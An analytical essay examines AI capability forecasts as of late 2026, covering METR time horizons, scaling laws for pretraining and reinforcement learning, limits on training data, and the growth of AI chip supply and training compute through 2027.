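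*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, at first looked too fast. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August 2025, but the actual figure was 75%. On one of its curves, the 80% time horizon reached four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes.

By November 2026 the group thought AI progress was ahead of the scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that, if METR's estimates for Anthropic are right, AI's speed-up of AI research is about five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. This verdict rests on an estimated speed-up based largely on unpublished evidence, whereas the earlier verdict rested on test scores. The result would still be remarkable, because Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had given an acceleration like this only about a 4% chance, according to Zvi's *Quickly,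 There's No Time*.

### Has powerful AI arrived?

The strongest evidence that AI capabilities have kept to the line comes from mathematics. Amodei's definition requires a model that can prove unsolved theorems. In November 2026, Zvi wrote in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. They had a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If that account holds up, the proof meets this part of the definition about as clearly as any result could, though it doesn't show whether the ideas came from Claude or from Alpöge, its human collaborator.

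Software comes next, with horizons of at least 16 hours. The definition also requires a model to carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own, as a good employee would, but the evidence for this is much weaker. A model's odds of success can vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. An employer who did not know in advance which group a task belonged to would have to check all the work.

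AI looks less capable in companies' records of their own AI use than on benchmarks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the 80% horizon implied by benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The benchmark horizon was 33 times the one from OpenAI's data and 41 times the one from Google's.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if it stayed constant, real work would trail the benchmarks by about 20 months at the four-month doubling rate, a mild delay. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Four months is a short period, and he had little data from Anthropic, where METR saw the acceleration. Still, this is the best evidence against treating the benchmark trend as a trend in useful work, and METR's own findings support it.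 The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

People also still intervene often in the work of AI agents. Help Net Security reported that, in OpenAI's September 2026 figures, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. Anthropic's researchers told METR that their work advances mainly with AI assistance and less through fully autonomous AI contributions, though there were signs that this would soon change.

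Models are weaker still at open-ended research. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures matter more than failures on an ordinary benchmark, because choosing a good question is a large part of a Nobel-winning scientist's work.

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said that GPT-6.2 Astra "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, agreed that it can solve extremely hard problems but found it poor at working out what a user wanted. Most of the reactions he collected were negative. Amodei's list of fields also includes writing, which Zvi considers AI "remarkably bad" at. METR describes agents as typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete,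 while Amodei's definition requires 10 to 100 times.

Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, had therefore not arrived by early December 2026. Models already outperform many experts on problems whose answers a computer can check, so they fall short mostly in judgement and in working unsupervised.

When Patel interviewed him again in early 2026 for *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said progress had gone roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two. He gave a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. About half of his remaining doubt was about events such as an invasion of Taiwan, and the rest was about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel or making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He expected models to handle software projects from end to end in one or two years.

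He also described models as "beginning to do PhD and professional stuff", and as further ahead in code. That is very close to his November 2024 description, but at a steady one grade a year, they should have moved up at least one grade since then. By his informal scale, models kept to the line in programming and perhaps fell behind it elsewhere. Since September 2026 he has argued publicly for slowing frontier AI development, so he may no longer want his predicted date to prove right.

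### What forecasters expect now

The METR report on Anthropic moved several forecasts within days. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project changed his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. He and his co-authors define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They all think this is likely to happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Zvi agrees that the forecast should move earlier but puts the chance of it happening in 2027 below 50%.

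The group now relies less on time horizons. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary for an "automated coder" from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using it. If horizons double every four months, that change alone makes the forecast date more than six months earlier. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

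Other forecasters give much later dates. Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from the public, has separate questions on "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system". Weakly general AI has to pass a fixed set of tests, while the general system must also control a robot well enough to assemble a model car. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction). It defined AGI as AI that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

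| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Zvi, November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | under 50% in 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | first general AI system | October 2032 |
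| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI | 2050, if before 2100 |

Different definitions explain some of these gaps. Amodei's powerful AI has no body, so it could arrive years before Metaculus's general system, and an AI that excels at AI research might still be a poor lawyer. But definitions explain very little of the largest gap. The AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about something close to that, and the median answer was 2050.

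Those two groups disagree about how fast AI will improve and how well success on checkable tasks will carry over to other work. The institute collected its experts' answers about six months before METR's report on Anthropic. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

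## Does more compute still buy more capability?

METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) track capability over time, so they can't show how much of the rise came from compute. Researchers can measure that by training models with different amounts of compute. These experiments show that more compute still improves models, but each further improvement takes several times as much compute as the last. The evidence is good for text prediction and for tasks that a computer can grade, but limited for other work.

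### The scaling law

To predict the next token of a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-ten chance would have a loss of 2.3. A scaling law relates the loss to training compute:

L(C) = L∞ + a × C^(−α)

- C is the training compute in FLOP, divided sensibly between a larger network and more text.
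- L(C) is the model's loss on text that it did not see in training.
- L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute.
- a sets how much loss lies above that floor, and its value depends on the units of C.
- α sets how quickly the loss above the floor shrinks as compute grows.

The loss has a floor because no model can predict text perfectly. A sentence that begins "She ordered the" has many reasonable endings. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) equates the floor with the entropy rate of the text, which is the uncertainty that remains about each token given all the earlier tokens. The floor therefore depends on the text, not the model. The rest of the loss, a × C^(−α), is the reducible error. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) found the same shape, a power law plus a constant, for images, video and mathematical problems.

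*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) estimated α at about 0.05 for text. At that value, ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89).

| Increase in compute | Reducible error that remains |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 89% |
| 100 times | 79% |
| 1,000 times | 71% |
| 100,000 times | 56% |
| 1,000,000 times | 50% |

Halving the reducible error therefore takes about a million times the compute. Aschenbrenner's best guess is that effective compute will grow by 5 OOMs from GPT-4 to the end of 2027, which would cut the reducible error by 44%. These figures may be somewhat pessimistic, because the curve that Kaplan and colleagues fitted had no term for irreducible loss, so their exponent of 0.05 describes the whole loss. If part of the loss is irreducible, the rest must have fallen by more than 11% for each tenfold increase in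 compute.

The law depends on ratios, so steady progress needs exponentially growing inputs. Suppose a company goes from 1 unit of compute to 10 and cuts its model's reducible error by 11%. Adding another 9 units the next year would cut the error by only 3%, and adding 9 more the year after would cut it by less than 2%. To keep cutting the error by 11% a year, the company would need 100 units and then 1,000.

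### From prediction to skill

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a small change in it can come with a large change in a particular skill or with none. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the model has a 1% chance of error at each, and any error ruins the result. The model then succeeds 37% of the time. If ten times the compute cuts the error rate by 11%, it succeeds 41% of the time, which a user might not notice. If the error rate halves, it succeeds 61% of the time. On a task of 1,000 steps, the model would almost always fail with or without either improvement. This example assumes that errors on the task shrink in line with the loss, which the scaling law does not imply.

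Skill can also keep improving after the loss has nearly stopped falling. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* reports that when researchers retrained image-generating models to classify photographs, larger models made fewer mistakes, even at sizes where the loss on generating images was levelling off.

The best evidence for a link between loss and reasoning comes from chess. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on human games and then used reinforcement learning to teach them chess puzzles. A model's loss after training on the games was a good predictor of the share of puzzles it solved after reinforcement learning. They found a similar pattern in a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, where, as with the chess puzzles, a program could check the answers.

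### Why expect the law to hold?

No theorem guarantees that the scaling law will continue to hold, so the argument for relying on it is inductive. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the law as a local empirical model because its slope can differ between ranges of compute.

The first reason to think more compute still improves capability is the trend's long record. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss fell predictably with compute over eight orders of magnitude. They saw no sign of the trend bending at the upper end, though they noted that it must flatten eventually. Leading companies now rarely publish their models' losses, so the public has to rely on indirect evidence or on company statements. Amodei, for example, told Patel in 2026 that pretraining is "continuing to give us gains", though he has an obvious interest in people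 believing this.

The second premise is that scaling has continued past earlier predicted limits. In 2025, *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, found no public evidence that reinforcement learning scaled usefully beyond a modest amount. It suggested that a paper on scaling laws might settle the question, and one appeared that October. This premise is weaker than it looks, because each limit had its own cause. For decades, engineers overcame one obstacle to faster processors after another, but clock speeds levelled off in the 2000s.

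The third premise is that developers can now use compute for pretraining (predicting text), reinforcement learning, or longer reasoning at inference. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports gains from all three in a single model. If the returns to one fall, a company can move its money to another.

This makes a general stall from diminishing returns less likely, but a chip shortage would still affect all three, because they all use chips. The three also depend on each other. In the chess experiments, models with more pretraining learned faster during reinforcement learning.

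### Scaling reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts each problem several times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how the results depend on compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

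R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the share of test problems the model solves, R₀ is that share before RL, and A is the ceiling R approaches. C is now the compute spent on RL, C_mid is the amount that produces half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, ten times C_mid gives 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times gives 99%.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. That is impressive for a method many researchers thought unpredictable, but the prediction extrapolates by only a factor of two. The ceiling is also specific to one model and one set of training problems. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, and a larger model raised it too.

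Companies describe RL gains as a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Microsoft AI (2026) reports such gains over thousands of training steps, and Meta reports them for Muse Spark. Amodei said Anthropic sees the same on a wide variety of tasks. This is consistent with the S-curve, whose middle is nearly straight on a logarithmic chart. Shen and colleagues used a straight line because most of their runs ended far too early to locate a ceiling. A company's straight line is therefore good evidence that RL is still working, but poor evidence of how much further it can go.

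Larger models seem to get more from RL. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on mathematics and found that the larger ones learned more efficiently. Shen and colleagues found that the best share of compute to use for RL rises with total compute, from 5% to 32% for one of their small chess models.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) makes the longest extrapolation, predicting the performance of game-playing agents at up to 100 times the compute of its small experiments. The researchers had agents attempt the same game levels, counted the higher score as a win, and calculated Elo ratings, as in chess. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 224 points in one game and 241 in the other, which on the usual Elo scale means the agent with more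 compute would win about four times in five. The agents' average scores did not extrapolate in this way, so whether a trend looks regular can depend on the measure. The researchers also argue that scaling laws won't exist for every RL environment.

For language models, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the reliability of such predictions varied with the training problems and the subject of the test. So RL has a usable scaling law in some settings, but none as general as the law for predicting text.

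### Did GPT-5 break the line?

Before GPT-5, each full generation of OpenAI's GPT models used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* But it probably used less than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

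One possible explanation is that GPT-4.5 had shown larger models to be a waste of money. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. But a model can follow the scaling law and still perform worse than a rival with better training. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow estimated a trend from eight Llama 3 models. Meta released them within eight months, too short a time for algorithms to improve much. GPT-4.5's benchmark scores were on or above that trend.

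Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI finding a cheaper way to improve its models. Until late 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on all later training. New reinforcement learning methods then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. For example, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training would now need $20 million and $2 million. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data.

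OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more time and experiments, as well as training tasks that it didn't yet have. Competitors were already taking customers. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore scaled RL as far as it could on a smaller model.

So the trend in compute for OpenAI's largest training runs broke, while the trend in capability continued. OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. In 2024, most of its compute went to experiments rather than final training runs or inference, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Measuring the company's effort by GPT-5's final run alone would leave out most of it.

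Moving compute to RL brought large gains partly because RL used so little at first. Suppose RL uses 1 unit of compute and pretraining uses 99.

| RL compute | Pretraining | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 100 |
| 10 | 99 | 109 |
| 100 | 99 | 199 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 1,099 |

The first hundredfold increase in RL compute only doubles total training compute, but the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by more than five. Epoch AI cites an estimate that RL compute is growing tenfold every four months, a rate at which the first hundredfold increase would take eight months. In September 2025, Epoch AI concluded that growth at this rate could not last much more than a year. It expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the model's place on the capability index doesn't show whether it took more compute to train than GPT-4.5.

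### Running out of text

The scaling law assumes that developers can find more text as their models grow. If a training run takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, and the best result comes from r tokens per parameter, then the number of tokens needed is

D = √(r × C / 6).

Training with ten times the compute takes only about three times the text if the ratio of text to parameters stays fixed, but that ratio has been rising. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. These models need less compute for the same performance but more text per active parameter. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates how much text future models of this kind would need.

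| Training run | Share of experts in use | r | Tokens needed | Possible source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 2026 | 1 in 8 | 120 | 280 trillion | 46 trillion, used 6 times |
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 2026 | 1 in 32 | 240 | 400 trillion | 40 trillion, used 10 times |
| 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 2028–29 | 1 in 32 | 240 | 1,400 trillion | 100 trillion, used 14 times |

For comparison, Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion tokens. A 2023 experiment found that training on the same text about five times is nearly as good as having five times as much text, and that up to 15 passes still help somewhat. But the experiment used less than a trillion tokens, and a commenter on the essay doubted that the result holds for larger collections, which already contain many descriptions of the same things, so a second pass might teach a model less.

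Epoch AI gave a more hopeful estimate in a study of scaling to 2030. Counting images, video and repeated use, it put the supply of training data in 2030 at the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens, which would be enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. The low end is close to the size of the run that *Slowdown After 2028* predicts will strain the supply, and the high end is thousands of times larger.

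Text written by models could add to the supply of training data, but the results are mixed. Shen and colleagues had their chess models generate possible continuations of a game, then trained the models on them. Compared with training on the answers alone, this helped larger models find correct solutions within 16 attempts. Cheng and colleagues trained two models on mathematical solutions written by a third. One of the two, which came from a different model family than the third, got worse on every kind of task outside mathematics.

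Companies can also pay people to produce data. Three suppliers of human-written data and RL problems each have more than $1 billion in annual recurring revenue, according to SemiAnalysis' *The future of Meta Superintelligence*.

If the pessimists are right, the supply of text will cap what pretraining can achieve, because a larger model trained repeatedly on the same text eventually stops improving. AI as a whole would still improve, but more slowly, since RL needs problems rather than text. In neither estimate does the shortage become severe before 2028, although developers may already be reusing text several times in 2027.

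### The cost of reinforcement learning and inference

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the new ways to spend compute give poor returns. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's published results to compare more RL with longer reasoning at inference. Matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute typically took 10,000 times the RL compute. He argues that such large increases in RL compute were possible only because RL started from a very low base, and that most future gains will have to come from longer reasoning. A developer pays for training once, but someone has to pay for inference every time the model does a task.

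Ord expects this to slow progress rather than stop it. In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, he predicted "a bit of slowdown" in 2026 and a more noticeable one from 2027. He thought RL compute could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that. He also expected METR's time horizons to keep rising, because they give little weight to cost.

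Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast, so an expensive result soon becomes cheap. It also describes the data on RL scaling as thin. This weakens the support for Ord's ratio of 10,000 to 100, but it doesn't show that the true ratio is better.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared the cost of AI with the cost of human work. A model will use more compute on a ten-hour task than on a one-hour task, just as a person costs more for ten hours than for one. The problem Ord describes would raise the ratio of AI cost to human cost, but this ratio had not risen at the time horizons of successive leading models. Even with AI spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons doubled about every three months. This is strong evidence that longer reasoning alone did not produce METR's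 trend, at least on its software tasks.

The supply of inference is also growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If agent capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year and the number of tasks stayed the same, the world could run 100 times as much inference per task in about three years. That is too slow to reach a 100-fold gain by the end of 2027.

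Ord is probably right that the phase when RL gains took little compute is ending, but the slowdown he predicted had not appeared in the ECI by September 2026. Of the four objections here, only his includes a forecast of slower progress before the end of 2027.

### Skills that a computer can't mark

RL works best when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. If skills learned in those fields don't carry over to others, more compute could produce models that are excellent at programming but still mediocre at judging a research plan.

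Cheng and colleagues tested this by training two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding coding problems improved Qwen's coding but didn't help on every other task. The models had only 12 to 14 billion parameters and the training was short, so the leading companies may do better with broader training.

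Amodei expects that they will. He told Patel that RL today resembles pretraining before GPT-2. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. Models began to generalise only when OpenAI trained them on a broad sample of the internet. He expects the same to happen as developers move from mathematics contests to many kinds of RL tasks. Meta's results offer some support, because during RL Muse Spark improved steadily on problems it had not seen in training. But generalising to new problems of a familiar kind is much easier than generalising to work that no program can mark.

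Researchers also disagree about whether RL teaches models anything new or only makes them more reliable at what they can already do. If it only improves reliability, the pretrained model limits what RL can achieve. Cheng and colleagues often found that RL models solved more mathematics problems on the first attempt, while the original models solved more when allowed 1,024 attempts. But on a planning task where the original model rarely succeeded, RL raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Shen and colleagues found that on hard chess puzzles, RL brought out correct moves that had almost never appeared before. RL seems able to turn a very rare success into a common one, which in practice can be as useful as a new skill.

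If transfer stays weak, progress will level off in some fields and continue in others. METR has already found such a gap, with models doing worse on tasks that need judgement. The gap would matter little to a 2027 forecast for AI that writes software, but a great deal to one for Amodei's powerful AI, which has to excel in most fields.

### Can language models reach human level at all?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, believes language models will not reach human-level intelligence, however large they become. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* summarises part of his argument. People learn a great deal from their senses before they learn to speak, while a language model starts with text. The current method works for text because a model can assign a probability to each of about 65,000 possible tokens. It cannot do this for every possible frame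 of video, since even a black-and-white 100-by-100-pixel image has 2^10,000 possible versions. LeCun thinks people and animals avoid this problem by predicting an abstract summary of what will happen instead of every detail.

Patel raised a similar objection with Amodei, based on the views of Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. The objection is that developers may be scaling the wrong thing, because a system that learned as people do would not need specially built training tasks to master a spreadsheet program.

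Amodei agreed that it is puzzling that models need trillions of tokens when people learn from far fewer words, but he guessed that this doesn't matter. He thinks training partly does what evolution did for the human brain, and that a trained model can learn quickly from material in its context. He added that the training tasks are meant to produce general ability, not to teach every skill separately. This explains why inefficient learning might be harmless, but it doesn't show that more text or more RL would teach a model what people learn from their senses.

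LeCun's objection describes a fundamental blocker, though a new training method might remove it. The objection does not imply a date when progress should slow, and even if he is right, a model could keep improving at mathematics and software throughout 2027. The weakness would probably appear first where powerful AI has to operate robots and laboratory equipment.

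## Is the supply of AI compute growing fast enough for the trend?

The world is probably adding AI chips fast enough to keep the largest training runs on trend through 2027, but users' demand for those chips appears to be growing faster than supply. Total computing capacity is also growing more slowly than the largest training runs. Leading companies have made up the difference by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which they cannot do indefinitely.

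### Four growth rates

"AI compute" can mean the operations in one training run, the chips one company uses, the chips on one site, or all the AI chips in the world.

| Quantity | Latest figure | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4, July 2025) | 4 to 5 times |
| One company's compute (OpenAI) | 1.7 million H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | about 4 times |
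| Largest single data centre | 1.1 million H100-equivalents, projected for July 2026 | 3.3 times |
| World total | 20 million H100-equivalents sold by end of 2025 | 2.5 times, for new capacity sold each quarter |

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their peak number of 8-bit operations per second. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The comparison uses chip specifications, and real performance can differ.

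Epoch AI estimates the world's total AI compute from chipmakers' revenue, prices and public statements, and most of its estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. In October 2026, it found that the capacity sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Its January estimate of 3.3 times a year since 2022 was for the total in existence and included the 2023 surge. The total still tripled in 2025. If quarterly sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the total will eventually grow at the same rate.

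Sales growth may have slowed further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. Any slowdown may be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, called Rubin, since the company had recorded no Rubin sales by July. Shipments of Google's chips haven't slowed. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. Those shipments provide more computing power than OpenAI's entire fleet had nine months earlier.

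OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its computing capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre power at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the number of chips from these figures, using the power needs of Nvidia's hardware and an assumed mix of chip models. Power tripled each year, while computing capacity roughly quadrupled because newer chips do more work per watt. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16 billion cloud bill for 2025 gives a similar total.

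The best evidence for 2026 is spending. In November, Epoch AI estimated that spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The computing power chips provide per dollar has historically risen about 30% a year, so tripling the budget would usually buy about four times the compute. It may have bought less in 2026, because the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30%.

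### The largest site

Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. It fitted a line to the ten record-holders between August 2024 and May 2026, when the record for the largest data centre rose from 80,000 to 760,000 H100-equivalents. The fitted line showed the record growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, doubling every seven months. When Epoch AI varied the data to allow for errors, most of the fitted growth rates were between factors of 2.3 and 5.1 a year.

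The record is about to fall behind that line. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and nothing much larger until the second half of 2027. It then projected a rapid recovery, with 2 million at a Google site in October 2027, 3.5 million at a site in Cedar Rapids in November and 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion site in January 2028.

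Epoch AI calls this a return to trend, but on its fitted line the record should pass 3.7 million around September 2027. Hyperion would be three or four months behind that line, a mild delay, even if Meta finishes it on schedule, and construction projects rarely finish early.

### The largest training run

GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. xAI's Grok 4, released about 28 months later, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a 25-fold increase, or 4x a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found almost the same growth rate, 4.1x a year, for notable models since 2010. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x.

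Epoch AI says it has limited data on closed models after early 2025. As of July 2026, the largest training run it had publicly estimated was still Grok 4, by then a year old. The claim that training compute stayed on trend in 2026 is therefore an extrapolation. It is plausible because the leading companies had far more chips than in 2025, but a company with more chips can still choose a smaller run, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

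We can at least check whether the hardware for an on-trend run existed. At 4 times a year from Grok 4, the largest run would reach about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2026 and 1.5 × 10²⁸ at the end of 2027. The operations in a run are

C = N × P × u × T,

where N is the number of chips, P is the peak speed of each, u is the fraction of that speed achieved in practice and T is the length of the run in seconds. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers. If u is 40%, Colossus 2 could complete about 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 16 bits. That is almost exactly the run the trend calls for at the end of 2026.

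The run for the end of 2027 would take the same site about 200 days at 8 bits, or about 400 days at 16 bits. It would need the whole site, whereas SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of programming tools. A developer could also wait for one of the larger sites and finish early in 2028, or network several sites together, which companies have shown to work at a smaller scale. The trend is therefore feasible through 2027, but with little margin. Growth of 5 times a year would require nearly twice as much compute by then.

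### Why runs can't keep getting longer

Some of the growth in training compute has come from training on the same chips for longer. In its 2024 study of scaling to 2030, Epoch AI found that training runs had lengthened by about 20% a year since 2010. Meta trained Llama 3.1 for 72 days, and people outside OpenAI guess that GPT-4 took about 100.

A longer run has a cost, because the developer has to start it earlier, with older methods. Suppose a company wants the best possible model on a fixed release date and can't change its algorithms once training begins. If algorithms improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length T gives effective compute proportional to

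T × e^(−gT).

This is largest when T = 1/g. Aschenbrenner's rate for algorithms is 0.5 OOMs a year, which makes g about 1.15 and the best run length around 10 months. A longer run ending on the same date would produce a worse model. If the company's cluster also grows by a factor of 3.3 each year, and it can't add chips to a run already under way, the best length falls to about five months.

A 100-day run that lengthened by 20% a year from 2023 would reach five months in 2025 and 10 months in 2029. If runs stopped lengthening then, growth in training compute would fall from 4 times a year to about 3.3 times unless clusters grew faster. Developers may tolerate longer runs if they expect slower progress in algorithms and chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* considers runs of up to three years, which would delay reaching the limit until 2031,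 with an 80% interval of 2028 to 2039. Few companies would wait three years for a run while competitors released new models.

Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers gives a similar one-time gain by doubling the speed of the same chips.

### Taking a larger share

A company's compute growth equals the growth in the world total multiplied by the growth in the company's share of it. If the total grows 2.5-fold in a year and the company's share rises from 10% to 16%, its compute grows fourfold.

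The leading companies started with a small enough share for this to work. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's operating AI compute, according to Epoch AI. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how long chips take to go from sale to use. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold, about 16 million were running by the end of the year if it takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

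Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) later gave an estimate for each company:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
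| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI total about 3.5 million, which is 22% of 16 million or 30% of 12 million. All five total 6.1 million, or 38% to 51%. Other uses include smaller language-model companies, image and video generation, biology, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

To see how long a rising share can make up the difference, suppose a group of companies has 25% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Its compute grows by a factor of 4 each year, and the world's grows by a factor of 2.5.

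| End of | Group's compute | World's compute | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 25 | 100 | 25% |
| 2026 | 100 | 250 | 40% |
| 2027 | 400 | 625 | 64% |
| 2028 | 1,600 | 1,563 | 102% |

The group would hold all the compute after about three years, but this result is sensitive to small changes in the growth rates. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the total and quadruple their compute each year while the total triples, and their share reaches about 80% only after five years. Either way, the share would stay below 100% through 2027. Competition for chips would become fierce well before the share reached 100%, since other users have long contracts and profitable businesses of their own.

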